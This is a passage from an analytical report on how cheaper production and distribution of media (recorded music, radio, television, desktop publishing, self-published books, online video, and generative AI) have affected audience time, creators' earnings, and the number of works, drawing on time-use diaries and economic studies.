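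| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | US, age 15 and over: television, reading, games, leisure computer use | Diary, main activity only | 3.5 |
| Ofcom, 2025 | UK, age 4 and over: video at home | Audience measurement panel | 4.4 |
| TiVo, in TV Technology, late 2025 | Video | Consumer survey | More than 5 |
| Nielsen, in Fortune, early 2016 | US adults: all media | Audience measurement | 10.7 |
| Bohn and Short, 2008 | US, age 2 and over: all media outside work | Combined sources, overlap counted twice | 11.8 |
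| EMARKETER, 2026 | US adults: all media | Forecast, overlap counted twice | 13.4 |

The American diaries show about nine hours of sleep, which leaves 15 waking hours. Media use as a main activity fills 23% of those hours in the diaries, while EMARKETER's total would fill 90%. Shapiro's ceiling of more than 75% makes sense only if it includes media that people use while doing something else. But when overlapping hours count twice, the length of the day does not cap the total, which can keep rising as long as people are willing to add a second screen.

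Totals from different sources are also hard to compare over time because each company chooses which media to count and how to handle overlap. The table's figures might suggest steady growth instead of the stable total that Woodbridge and O'Hare describe, but these differences in method make both readings uncertain.

### Recent changes in media time

EMARKETER makes the most direct claim about AI's effect on total attention. Its *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* (2026) reports that generative AI platforms added screen time without reducing the use of other media. It forecasts that the average American adult will spend 16 minutes a day on these platforms in 2026. If EMARKETER is right that other media lost no time, total attention was not fixed, at least as EMARKETER counts it.

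The claim is stronger than the evidence supports, partly because the figures are forecasts. The later forecast was also the company's first to estimate generative AI separately, so some of the 31 extra minutes may come from a change in what the company counts. Its estimate of AI use also includes writing, coding and research. Someone who spends an hour fixing a spreadsheet with a chatbot may watch just as much television, because they would otherwise have spent that hour fixing it without one. Such use is little evidence of how AI songs or videos affect other songs and videos.

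Video viewing in Britain has fallen slightly. People watched an average of 4 hours and 30 minutes a day at home in 2024, a minute less than in 2023, according to informitv's *The rise of YouTube viewing in the UK* (2025). In 2025 the average was 4 hours and 23 minutes. Viewing of traditional channels, live or recorded, fell by 14 minutes. Broadcasters' on-demand services and subscription or ad-funded streaming each gained three minutes, while video-sharing platforms stayed at 51 minutes.

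Streaming replaced less than half of what traditional television lost. Ofcom attributes part of the decline to the sports calendar, because 2024 had both the Olympics and a European football championship.

People can watch less at home without spending less time on media overall. British adults spent four and a half hours a day online in 2025, ten minutes more than the year before, according to Reuters' *Britons watch YouTube for 51 minutes a day, regulator Ofcom says* (2025). Watching a video on a phone at home counts as both home viewing and time online, so subtracting the drop in one from the rise in the other does not give the change in total media time.

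Time spent on social media may have passed its peak in much of the world. A Financial Times column carried by The Irish Times in 2025 described data from the research company GWI, which surveyed the online habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. Across the developed world, people aged 16 and over spent an average of two hours and 20 minutes a day on social platforms at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022. Teenagers and people in their twenties, previously the heaviest users, cut back most. Use was still rising in North America, where it was 15% higher than in Europe.

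The column suggests that poor content, including AI slop, is driving people away from social media. The timing only partly supports this. Time spent on social media peaked in 2022, when AI video was still rare, and the data end before Meta and OpenAI announced their AI video apps in September 2025. GWI's figures show that people had become less likely to use social media to keep up with friends or express themselves, and more likely to open it just to fill spare time. That change began years before generative AI, so AI could have sped up the decline but is unlikely to have started it.

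The diaries show far less social media use than these surveys do. Games and leisure computer use, the category that includes social media, took 37 minutes a day in the United States in 2025. PPC Land reports that the trade body VAB analyzed the same diaries and attributed 24 of those minutes to games. That would leave about 13 minutes for social media and all other leisure computer use. Many people presumably check their phones in short bursts during other activities, just as they listen to the radio while cooking.

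### Where attention can still grow

Young people are closest to a limit on total time, at least for video. British people aged 16 to 24 watched 3 hours and 8 minutes of video a day at home in 2025, 11 minutes less than in 2024. Even their time on video-sharing platforms fell by eight minutes a day. Ofcom thinks young people may be reaching saturation in streaming and on-demand video, as social media, games and other online entertainment compete for their time. Its figures leave out viewing away from home, which probably matters more for this group than for any other.

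Older people's viewing time is still growing. Britons aged 75 and over watched 6 hours and 30 minutes a day in 2025, 33 minutes more than in 2022. Their live viewing fell slightly in 2025, but their streaming and on-demand viewing rose by more. A new work aimed at this audience could gain hours of viewing without existing works losing as many.

In American time-use diaries for 2025, people aged 15 and over averaged 5.2 hours of leisure a day. They spent 3.5 of those hours, or about two thirds, on television, reading, games and leisure computer use. The rest went to socialising, sport, relaxing and other pursuits, and media use could still expand into some of that time, as it did over the past decade.

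People aged 35 to 44 had the least leisure, at 3.9 hours a day, and those aged 75 and over had the most, at 7.4. Boik and colleagues estimate that in 2008, households earning under $15,000 spent 979 minutes a week on their home computers, compared with 835 for those earning over $100,000. They interpret this as a sign that people with higher incomes have more valuable things to do with their time. The appeal of other activities may limit these people's media use more than the length of the day does.

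Time spent on one medium can fall while total media time grows. Newspaper reading in American homes fell from 18 minutes a day in 1960 to seven in 2005. Traditional television viewing grew every year from 1949 until the 2009–10 season and then declined, according to Nielsen data reported by Fortune (2015). In May 2026, streaming made up 48.6% of the time Americans spent watching television, according to Nielsen's *Streaming Hits 48.6% of Total TV Usage in May* (2026). A new streaming series competes mainly for evening hours that people already spend in front of a screen.

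Audio has more room to grow because people can listen while their hands and eyes are busy. In Great Britain, the share of adults who listen to a podcast at least once a month rose from 18% in 2019 to 39% in 2026. In-vehicle listening rose from 21% of all radio hours in early 2022 to 26% in early 2026. A podcast can fill a drive that would otherwise have been silent, but drivers can give it only the attention they don't need for driving.

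## Recorded music and broadcasting

Within a few decades, the phonograph, radio and sound film let people hear music without a musician present, so they could listen while they cooked or drove. These technologies caused music's first abundance shock, a fast, large rise in the number of works available because production or distribution has become cheaper. Writing a song and playing it once took as much work as before, but people in thousands of rooms could now hear the same performance.

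There are few reliable figures for how long people listened to music in those decades. Musicians' employment is better documented, so the early evidence is more about producers than audiences.

### Sousa's objections in 1906

The American bandleader and composer John Philip Sousa (1906), in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, compared phonographs and player pianos to the English sparrow, which Americans had welcomed and which then destroyed native songbirds. He worried mainly that if families could hear music at home without practising, children would lose interest in lessons, amateurs would disappear and music teachers would have no pupils. He wrote that people were already buying fewer of the cheaper instruments, but he gave no figures.

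Sousa expected girls to listen to machines "hour for hour" and finally give up studying music, a prediction close to the saturation argument. He also complained that a machine never tires, whereas a country dance band had to rest, which gave the dancers time to talk to one another.

He admitted that the machines gave some pleasure to families who had no time to learn an instrument or go to concerts. Their listening took little from any musician. But if a child swapped an hour at the piano for an hour with the phonograph, total listening hours would rise even though the child had lost an hour of playing.

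His other complaint was that manufacturers could sell thousands of copies of a march and pay its composer nothing. American copyright law did not yet cover records or piano rolls, and a federal appeals court had just ruled that a perforated roll was not a copy of the sheet music. Sousa warned that composers would stop writing or keep their work in manuscript. A change in the law could fix this without making music less abundant, and *John Philip Sousa and ‘The Menace of Mechanical Music’* describes his essay as part of a campaign for the copyright revision of 1909. Sousa's own band made many recordings, and he admitted his personal interest.

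### Sound film and theatre musicians

Before sound film, cinemas hired musicians to accompany silent pictures. By 1926, about 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas, according to *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, a history from Local 802, the New York branch of the American Federation of Musicians. They made up a fifth of the union's membership. A 15-piece orchestra could cost a cinema nearly $50,000 a year, while sound equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000. At those prices, a cinema that dismissed its orchestra would recover the cost of the equipment in two to four months.

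*The Birth of the Talkies* quotes a 1931 Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that 9,885 of the roughly 20,000 musicians employed in cinemas in 1928 lost their jobs during the two years in which sound film spread. The Depression began in the same period, so some of them might have lost their jobs even without sound film.

Time's *Weber v. Robots* reported that the union fought back with advertisements showing a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog, which ran in some 600 newspapers. Some claims about the damage were exaggerated. Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930) stated that sound film had put most of 140,000 professional musicians out of work, which is impossible if cinemas had employed only 20,000. The same report said that 400 studio musicians in New York and Hollywood now supplied music replayed 17,000 to 20,000 times around the country. That is about one studio job for every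 25 lost by cinema musicians.

Weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Local 802. The increase shows that a medium can gain a large audience while many of the people who used to work in it lose their livelihoods. It does not show that filmgoers preferred recorded music to a live orchestra, because they also got spoken dialogue.

### The recording ban of 1942–44

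The union later tried to recover some of the lost income by cutting off the supply of new recordings. On 1 August 1942 its president, James Petrillo, ordered members to stop making commercial records. According to Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening*, he claimed that recording was ruining the jobs of 60% of the members. Members could still play live on the radio, and they later made some records for servicemen.

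University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* identifies royalties as the main issue. NAB (1943), the broadcasters' trade body, opposed the ban and stressed Petrillo's admission that he had called the strike without first making any demands.

Record companies had stockpiled recordings in the weeks before the ban, and they searched their back catalogues for possible hits. Because recordings last, a company could keep selling music for a while without any musicians, an advantage that a silent-era cinema facing a strike would not have had.

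The ban still achieved its immediate aim. Decca signed an agreement in September 1943, and RCA and Columbia gave in on 9 November 1944. According to WorldHistory.us, the companies agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and two cents per record into a union fund for musicians. The site says RCA and Columbia gave in because wartime limits on shellac, the material used for records, were easing and they feared Decca would flood the market.

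These payments were small compared with the earlier losses. Sales of a million records would have generated payments of between $2,500 and $20,000. At 1920s cinema orchestra rates, even the higher sum would have paid only six musicians for a year.

The money also went to the fund instead of to the musicians who played on the records. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls Petrillo the enemy of recording musicians and says the strike, which lasted more than 27 months, cost them millions of dollars in wages. Musicians' interests conflicted because recording gave work to some and took it from others.

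### Television and the pay of entertainers

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that when technology lets one performer serve a larger audience, stars earn more and demand for other performers falls. Koenig (2021) tested this in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, using the spread of American television in the 1940s and 1950s.

In Koenig's model, a show earns π(st)^(1/φ), where t is the performer's talent, s is the size of the venue, π is the price and φ measures how hard it is to serve a large audience. If φ is 2, a performer with twice another's talent brings in 41% more revenue at the same venue. If new technology lowers φ to 1, the more talented performer brings in twice as much as the other. The best performers also get the largest venues, which widens the gap.

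Early television stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience than the few hundred people they typically played to. An earlier draft of *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* estimates that a local station nearly tripled the audience of top entertainers. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, filming moved to national centres.

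Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. He compared changes in their pay between places that gained a station and places that did not.

| Position in the US wage distribution | Effect of a local station on the share of entertainers there |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Doubled, from about 4% to 8% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rose by about half, but the data cannot rule out no change |
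| 90th to 95th percentile | Rose slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell |
| Bottom 25% | Rose |

The number of entertainers fell by about 13% in places that received a television signal, though a fall of 1% or 25% would also be consistent with the data.

Koenig has good evidence that television caused the change in pay. In 1948 the government stopped issuing new station licences for four years after discovering an error in its model of signal interference. Top pay for entertainers did not rise in places where the freeze blocked stations. In places that did get stations, doctors, engineers and managers saw no rise in top pay. The effect on local entertainers disappeared after videotape ended local filming. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station, reportedly went back to teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

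Television mostly benefited people who already earned a lot. Koenig traced the television stars of 1950 in the 1940 census and found that roughly 60% had been in the top tenth of earners.

The study measures entertainers' pay, so it does not show how much viewers gained. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), Koenig said that hearing two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than seeing one good show. If so, viewers gained from the same change that put ordinary entertainers out of work.

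Television favoured stars by letting more people watch the same show. A technology that mainly increases the number of shows won't necessarily favour stars in the same way, because the new shows can also take viewers from them.

### Business stealing among radio stations

Radio is well suited to measuring business stealing because each city has its own stations and listeners. Stations are free to listeners and earn money by selling advertising. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, the economists Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel studied 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how total listening changes with the number of stations, how the price of advertising changes with total listening, and what it costs to run a station.

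They inferred the cost of running a station from the number of stations in a city. If a city has ten, the cost must be no more than each of the ten earns, but more than an eleventh would earn.

They used a nested logit model to separate new listening from business stealing. They estimated its parameter σ, which approaches 1 as stations become interchangeable, at about 0.8.

In 2001 about 12% of people were listening to commercial radio at an average moment between 6 a.m. and midnight. With that share and a σ of 0.8, the formula implies that more than 80% of a new station's audience comes from other stations. With a σ of 0, the figure would be 12%. New stations therefore mainly divided up the existing audience, even though most people weren't listening to the radio at any given moment. An industry can have a lot of business stealing even when people still have plenty of time to give it.

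Each new station also had to pay for staff, equipment and music rights. Berry and Waldfogel concluded that there were about four times as many stations as would be best for stations and advertisers together. In the published version of *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, the loss to these two groups was 45% of the industry's revenue, compared with 40% in the 1996 draft.

This calculation leaves out the extra stations' value to listeners. Berry and Waldfogel found that the actual number of stations would be ideal if extra programming were worth about three times as much to listeners as the extra listeners were worth to advertisers. Advertisers paid 4.5 cents for an hour of one person's listening, according to the draft, so the programming would have to be worth about 14 cents an hour to listeners. That is a modest sum for an hour of entertainment, but it applies to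 the extra listening, which people would have missed least.

### Radio stations with different formats

Treating all stations alike can exaggerate business stealing, because a country station takes few listeners from a news station. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016), in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, therefore sorted stations into ten formats, such as country, rock and news/talk. In the two largest, they also separated high-quality from low-quality stations, judging quality by a station's audience relative to others in its format.

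One study used data on 4,362 radio stations in 163 markets in 2001 to estimate which stations an imaginary planner would keep if the planner cared only about stations and advertisers. In most formats, the planner would remove 50–60% of the stations.

The figure was closer to 20% for stations playing current hits or oldies, mainly because a typical city had at most one of each. For the two largest formats, the range of possible estimates was too wide to show whether there were too many low-quality stations.

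When Berry and colleagues applied the older method to the new data, they again found an excess of about 74%. They could not identify exactly why the newer method gives a lower figure. One likely reason is that σ was about 0.9 when they treated all stations as alike, but only 0.59 between stations in the same format in the newer model's main version.

Stations also spent too much on quality, by the planner's standard. In 80% of markets with a high-quality station in the mainstream format (adult contemporary and similar music), converting one such station to a cheaper, low-quality one would have left stations and advertisers better off overall. The same was true in 94.9% of markets with a high-quality news/talk station. Better programmes, like extra stations, can draw listeners away from other stations, but listeners presumably enjoy them more.

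Berry and colleagues also tried to estimate whether listeners' losses would outweigh the planner's savings. Removing the excess stations would leave stations and advertisers $1.8 billion a year better off but reduce the radio audience by 6.02 million. The lost listeners would have to value a year of radio at $299 each, on average, to cancel the gain. A basic satellite radio subscription cost about $174 a year in 2013, so they thought there were probably too many stations even after counting listeners' losses.

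This comparison understates the case for the extra stations. The 6.02 million is the fall in the average number of people listening at any moment between 6 a.m. and midnight. One such "listener" represents 18 hours of listening a day, or 6,570 hours a year, so $299 comes to less than five cents an hour. Someone who paid $174 for satellite radio and listened for two hours a day would pay about 24 cents an hour.

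Another of their calculations gives a similar result. Listeners' losses would cancel the savings only if the average New Yorker aged 12 or over valued access to all the city's stations at about $44 a year. Berry and colleagues suggest this may be a lot, but it is only a quarter of the price of the satellite subscription. Satellite subscribers are probably keener on radio than most people, so neither comparison is conclusive. The evidence that stations took listeners from one another is much stronger than the evidence that society had too many stations.

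The number of stations is also a poor guide to variety. Berry and colleagues cite an earlier study of the mergers that followed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which found that fewer stations entered the market but programming became more varied. An owner of two stations has a reason to make them different, because otherwise they compete for the same listeners.

### The gain from three times as many songs

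New music releases in the United States tripled between 2000 and 2008, as digital tools made recording and distribution much cheaper. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated what listeners gained from such an increase when nobody can predict which songs will succeed.

They used sales of individual digital tracks in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries to work out each song's appeal from its share of the market in 2011. They then estimated how well a record company could have predicted that appeal from what it knew before release, including the artist's earlier sales, age and genre and the song's label. They fitted this forecast to songs from 2010 and applied it to songs from 2011, where it explained about 32% of the differences in appeal.

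Aguiar and Waldfogel then modeled the American market of 2011 without digital technology. They ranked that year's releases by predicted appeal and removed the bottom two thirds, about 90,000 songs. Some of these had turned out to be popular. Having the removed songs available was worth $10.09 million to consumers that year. With perfect prediction, the gain would have been $0.51 million, which gives the ratio of nearly 20 between the random and the conventional long tail. These figures come from the version published in 2018, and a 2016 draft gives the same rounded ratio.

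The ratio barely changes with σ, but it depends heavily on how well companies can predict success. With a forecast that explained 41% of the differences, the ratio fell to 13. When Aguiar and Waldfogel added information to the forecast, so that it explained 43%, the ratio fell to 7.6. Real companies hear the songs and meet the artists, so they may well predict better than a model based on sales records.

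The gain in dollars was small. Aguiar and Waldfogel put the gain from all the extra releases since 2000 at $43.49 million for 2011, about 0.6% of the $7 billion that Americans spent on recorded music. Listeners still had more than two million other songs, and many songs are close substitutes. The dollar figure is less certain than the ratio because it depends on an assumption about how buyers respond to prices.

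$43.49 million is about 14 cents per American, before accounting for any extra searching. If people value their time at $10 an hour, an extra 50 seconds of searching per person per year would cancel that benefit.

Searching may have become easier, however. In the 2016 draft, Aguiar and Waldfogel point out that playing an unfamiliar song on traditional radio takes up the time of thousands of listeners, many of whom will dislike it. An online service can test the song on a few people who already like similar music.

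### Did new music get better or worse?

*Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* (Waldfogel, 2015) examined albums released between 1980 and 2010, along with their sales, radio play and reviews. The number of new albums rose sharply after 2000, mainly because of independent labels and digital-only albums.

Independent labels also produced a growing share of the albums that sold well, and more albums succeeded without much play on traditional radio. The major labels can usually sign the most promising artists. If listeners had been unable to sort through the new releases, albums from lesser-known labels should have been the first to go unnoticed.

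Sales also became less concentrated in the top albums, whereas television had concentrated entertainers' incomes at the top. This fits the difference between a technology that lets more works reach the market and one that gives each performer a larger audience.

Most songs sell less as they get older, so researchers who judge quality by release year need to adjust for a song's age. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite two earlier studies, one by Waldfogel alone and one by both, as evidence that the quality of new music has risen since the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999. Quality here means how good the music people discovered turned out to be. This measure can rise even if most of the added songs are poor, and it leaves out good songs that nobody discovered.

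### File sharing and the fall in revenue

Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by 70% after 1999, according to Aguiar and Waldfogel, while the number of releases rose. The two trends mostly had different causes, so they don't show that abundance made music less valuable. File sharing let people get the same songs without paying. A listener who copied an album for free could enjoy it as much as one who bought it, so revenue could fall while the value to listeners rose.

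In Aguiar and Waldfogel's model, extra releases cannot reduce total revenue, because business stealing only moves revenue from one artist to another and any new buyers add to the total. But the model assumes a constant price, and in reality extra releases could reduce total revenue by pushing prices down.

Aguiar and Waldfogel do not estimate how much of the fall was due to file sharing. Other changes, such as the switch from buying albums to buying single songs, may also have contributed.

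The average release can lose income for both reasons at once. If total revenue falls by 70% while the number of releases triples, a release that earned the average of $100 before would now earn $10. The fall in revenue accounts for $70 of the loss, and dividing the remaining revenue among more releases accounts for the other $20. This is only an illustration, because the actual figures cover different periods and places. AI tracks on streaming services could cause the second kind of loss even without piracy.

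Sousa had warned that composers would stop publishing if others could use their music without paying. After 1999, musicians released more recordings even as revenue collapsed. But the cost of making and releasing a recording had also fallen steeply, so the increase does not show that payment is unimportant to musicians. In Aguiar and Waldfogel's model, the cost per song had to fall from about $1,800 to $19 for the number of releases to triple. Many musicians could also earn money from live performances, which brought in $4.35 billion in the United States in 2011.

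## Desktop publishing and self-published books

Scholars complained about the number of books well before Europe had printing presses. In 1255 Vincent of Beauvais said he had compiled extracts from many authors because time was short and memory unreliable. By 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the daily growth in books would make the coming centuries as barbarous as those after the fall of Rome. *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* (Blair, 2003) describes the tools that readers built in response. Alphabetical indexes and collections of excerpts date from the 13th century and spread further with print, while the book review was a newer invention. Many of these tools were very long themselves. Baillet's guide to which works deserved to survive ran to nine volumes, although he had finished only half of it. Critics thought such shortcuts were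 ruining scholarship, but readers kept buying them. *Too Much to Know* (Delbourgo, 2011) notes that the Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller claimed to have written 9,000 book reviews in 31 years, or more than five a week.

### What became cheap in 1985

Apple introduced the LaserWriter, a laser printer for its Macintosh computer, in January 1985 at a price of $6,995, according to *The Apple LaserWriter, The First Laser Printer for a Microcomputer*. PageMaker, a program for laying out text and pictures on screen, came out the same year. The Computer History Museum's *Desktop Publishing* credits the two products, along with other Macintosh programs, with starting desktop publishing. One person could now make a finished page that a commercial printer could copy.

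Until then, small publications had paid a print shop to set their type. Danish (1985) put the price at $35–45 per tabloid page in *LaserWriter Revolution*, an article for a Macintosh users' group. By 1986 a computer, software and laser printer cost about $10,000 together, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For $10,000, you can put a type shop on your desk top*. At $40 a page, the equipment would pay for itself after 250 pages, not counting the operator's time. A 16-page weekly would reach that point in about four months. One software company that had been sending out 15,000 to 20,000 pages of manuals a year brought the work in-house in January and had recovered its costs by August.

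The costs of printing copies, delivering them and persuading people to read them did not change. Quality also limited desktop publishing. *Notes on the Printed Letter*, from another Macintosh users' group, advised businesses to pay for real typesetting when their image depended on it, and noted that the magazine MacWorld did so.

Desktop publishing helped small publications most, because typesetting costs the same however many copies are printed. If a 16-page paper paid $640 an issue for typesetting and 20 cents a copy for printing and delivery, doing its own typesetting would save 39% of these costs with 5,000 readers, but only 6% with 50,000. The new titles that The Christian Science Monitor found in 1986 were specialised, and included a magazine for hot-air balloonists and a tabloid for musicians buying used instruments. The newspaper reported that typesetting costs would have made such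 magazines impossible a few years earlier.

Danish expected a boom in small newspapers but was less sure that the business would become easier for new editors to enter, since it had been growing more monopolistic for 40 years. David Goodstein, a market researcher, expected a bigger change. He told The Christian Science Monitor that authors with their own equipment would alter who controlled what got into print.

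### Thin records of what followed

The best count of new magazines comes from Samir Husni, a journalism professor in Mississippi who searched newsstands with his family. He counted 234 new American magazines for 1985 and 704 for 2009, as he recalls in *25 Years of Samir Husni's Guide to New Magazines and Still Counting* (2010). Publishers launched nearly 500 in 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Newstand News*, so the number roughly doubled in the first three years of desktop publishing.

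The timing fits, but the count began in 1985, so it cannot show whether launches were already rising before then. Husni may also have become better at finding new magazines. And some of them did not need cheap typesetting. Mirabella, for example, a women's magazine backed by Rupert Murdoch, sold 700,000 copies of its first issue in 1989.

Only half of the magazines launched in 1988 were being published a year later, and Husni expected 20% to last four years. Readers and advertisers were evidently still selective. Husni thought people glanced at a cover for two to five seconds before deciding, and complained that there were "more skimmers than readers these days".

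The data on newsletters are worse. By one rough estimate, there were about 10,000 subscription newsletters, more than two thirds of them founded in the 1980s. But that decade includes five years before the LaserWriter, and because many newsletters fail, most of those in existence at any time will be fairly new. For books, Macmillan's *Annual Numbers of New Book Titles Published, Selected Years* assembles American figures going back to 1778, but changes in method in 1997 and in 2004–07 brought more publications into the count, so comparing the years before 1985 with the 2000s would exaggerate the growth. Desktop publishing probably helped small magazines and newsletters to start, but these figures don't show how many it added or whether people spent more time reading as a result.

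Complaints are easier to find. Computer magazines were running articles on badly designed pages by 1986 and 1987. EDUCAUSE's *An economical, low-effort newsletter gets the job done* argues that desktop publishing could have made newsletters less work for computing departments, but more often made them "thicker and flashier". If that was typical, staff used the time they saved to produce more pages, which also took readers more time. This is close to Simon's worry about computers that give out more information than they take in.

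### E-books and cheap distribution

As late as 2006, an author who hoped for commercial success needed an agent to win over an editor at a large publishing house. Agents rejected most manuscripts, and most published books failed commercially, according to *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* (Waldfogel, 2017). Amazon launched its Kindle e-book reader at the end of 2007. Its Kindle Direct Publishing service let authors upload a manuscript and sell it in many countries without an agent, an editor or a publisher.

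Self-published authors also kept more of each sale, receiving 50–70% of the price compared with 15–25% for traditionally published authors, according to Fortune (2016). They could therefore charge far less than publishers and still earn as much per copy. For example, an author who receives 70% of the price earns $2.10 from a $3 book, while one who receives 20% earns that amount only if the book sells for $10.50.

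Bowker, the company that issues book identification numbers (ISBNs) in the United States, counted the growth in *Self-Publishing in the United States, 2008-2013* (2014).

| Year | Self-published print books | Self-published e-books | Total ISBNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 77,132 | 8,336 | 85,468 |
| 2009 | 96,724 | 14,635 | 111,359 |
| 2010 | 114,108 | 38,763 | 152,871 |
| 2011 | 158,674 | 88,238 | 246,912 |
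| 2012 | 234,931 | 158,490 | 393,421 |
| 2013 | 302,622 | 155,942 | 458,564 |

Print accounts for 60% of the increase, even though e-books took off in the same years. This is partly because of printing on demand, in which a company prints a copy only after someone orders it, so the author does not have to pay for copies that may never sell. CreateSpace, Amazon's service for printed books, went from 11,498 ISBNs in 2008 to 186,926 in 2013.

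The other part is that the table omits many of the books that the Kindle made possible, because e-books from Kindle Direct Publishing do not need an ISBN, as Publishers Weekly points out. The small fall in e-books in 2013 may only mean that more authors were using Amazon. The table can also count a book twice, because an author who publishes it in print and as an e-book often uses two ISBNs. A Bowker director said that the figures "indicate trends rather than absolutes".

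The number of self-published titles kept rising, from 1.19 million in 2017 to 1.68 million in 2018, according to Publishers Weekly's *Number of Self-Published Titles Jumped 40% in 2018*. The 2018 total was about 20 times the 2008 figure. Publishers Weekly's *Self-Publishing Is Thriving, According to Bowker Report* (2023) gives a lower total for 2018, 1.55 million, apparently because the later count required a subject code as well as an ISBN. It gives 2.30 million for 2021, which was lower than in either of the two previous years, though one large order from a single platform had inflated the 2019 figure.

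ISBN counts can miss even a very large change in the number of books released. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) finds that monthly Amazon releases nearly tripled during the AI years, but ISBN counts show no sign of the increase.

### Self-published bestsellers

Waldfogel told Knowledge at Wharton that most self-published books "are big losers", but that many bestsellers began as self-published books. Waldfogel and Reimers (2015), in *Storming the gatekeepers*, found that originally self-published books began to appear on bestseller lists in 2011 and made up a tenth of the listings and a tenth of estimated unit sales by 2013. In romantic fiction their share was almost a third, and Waldfogel puts it above 40% by 2014.

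These successes fit the random long tail, but Cader (2014) reported in *The Truth About 2013's Top 100 Books* that no self-published title made USA Today's list of the year's 100 bestselling books. This is compatible with Waldfogel and Reimers's finding because they counted a book as self-published if it began that way, even if a large publisher bought it after its early success. A book that sells very well for only a few weeks can also miss an annual top 100.

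The bestseller shares still overstate what readers gained. A list has a fixed number of places, so each self-published book on it pushes another book off, and readers gain only the difference in value between the two. Some of the successful authors might also have found a publisher but preferred the higher royalties and greater control, so their books might have reached readers anyway. In a Bowker survey of authors who had obtained ISBNs, described in Publishers Weekly, 11% had a traditional publisher and were also publishing some work themselves.

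### Book revenue and reading time

Sales of e-books for general readers in the United States rose from $69 million in 2008 to $1.5 billion in 2012 and then levelled off, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Publishing Ecosystem in the Digital Era*. The economist Richard Gilbert, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, estimates that e-books made up about a quarter of sales in that market by the end of 2013. The print market survived, despite publishers' fears that e-books would destroy it. Waldfogel adds that book revenue never fell the way music revenue did after Napster.

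So a large rise in the number of titles did not have to reduce what the whole industry earned. But the two trends are little evidence of cause, because the Kindle brought cheap e-books from established publishers at the same time as self-published ones, and either could have supported total sales. Piracy was also less of a problem for books than for music.

Waldfogel and Reimers estimate that prices also fell by 10–15% over four years, and that this was worth $2–3 billion a year to consumers. Because this gain came from lower prices, readers would have had it even if nobody had published any extra titles. Not all of it had to come out of authors' incomes, since an e-book costs almost nothing to copy and deliver.

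The average title probably earned less. Peukert and Reimers (2018), in *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*, say that the number of new books available almost doubled after self-publishing platforms arrived. Even if print sales had held steady and every e-book sale had been an extra sale, e-books, at a quarter of the market, would have raised total revenue by only a third.

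Self-published e-books later followed a similar pattern. They brought in about $575 million on Amazon around 2016, according to Fortune, and $874 million across three large retailers in 2022, according to Publishers Weekly. The yearly number of self-published ISBNs nearly doubled between 2017 and 2021. The revenue estimates come from different trackers, and the earlier one covers only Amazon, which then had about 80% of the e-book market, so revenue probably grew by less than the difference between the two figures.

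By 2022, self-published books made up 51% of e-book copies sold but only about 34% of e-book revenue, so the average self-published copy sold for about half as much as one from a publisher. A $4 novel can take as many hours to read as an $8 one, so revenue shares can understate how much reading time goes to self-published books.

Reading time is hard to compare with the number of titles because American time diaries group books with newspapers and magazines under leisure reading. Sales are a poor substitute because people leave many of the books they buy unread. Reading almost certainly did not grow as fast as the number of titles. If the number of new titles doubled, someone who read new books for 20 minutes a day would have to read for 40 minutes to keep the average time per title the same. It is not known whether the time people spent on self-published books came from other books, television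 or no particular activity.

### From publishers' judgment to readers' ratings

In 1985 a would-be publisher with a laser printer still had to pay for copies before knowing whether anyone wanted them, and a newsagent had to give up shelf space to sell them. Those costs kept many weak titles from reaching readers. An unsold e-book adds no cost for the author or the shop, so self-published books could reach the market without anyone judging them first.

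Professional reviewers could not keep up with the number of new books. According to Waldfogel, newspapers and magazines together published roughly 50,000 book reviews a year, and the largest outlets covered about 8,000 titles. Even if those largest outlets had reviewed only self-published books, they would have covered fewer than 2% of the ISBNs that Bowker counted for 2013. *Digitization and Product Discovery* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2019) describes how crowd ratings came to cover far more books than critics could. By 2014, the website Goodreads had 10 million reader reviews of 700,000 titles, or about 14 per title.

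Even before the Kindle, online shops had also made obscure books easier to find. A local bookshop might stock 50,000 titles, while Amazon could offer a million. Waldfogel cites a 2003 estimate that this wider choice was worth $1 billion a year to American consumers. The estimate depends on people being able to find the books they want, which they could do by searching for a title or an author. Search helps new, unknown writers less, and they depend more on ratings, which they start without. A book that does well early can attract more readers partly because others have read it, while an equally good one stays unnoticed.

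## Online video

YouTube opened in 2005 and let people publish video without a gatekeeper or the expense of making copies, much as Kindle Direct Publishing later did for books. An amateur with a camcorder could already make a film but had no cheap way to get it to strangers. YouTube stored and delivered the film for free and earned money from advertising. Phones with cameras then made filming almost free too. A phone clip can be made in the time it takes to watch it, while a novel takes months to write even if publishing it costs nothing.

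Nobody can browse billions of videos, so YouTube's recommendation software predicts what each person will watch and offers a short list. It does much of the sorting that publishers and broadcasters used to do.

### Growth in uploads

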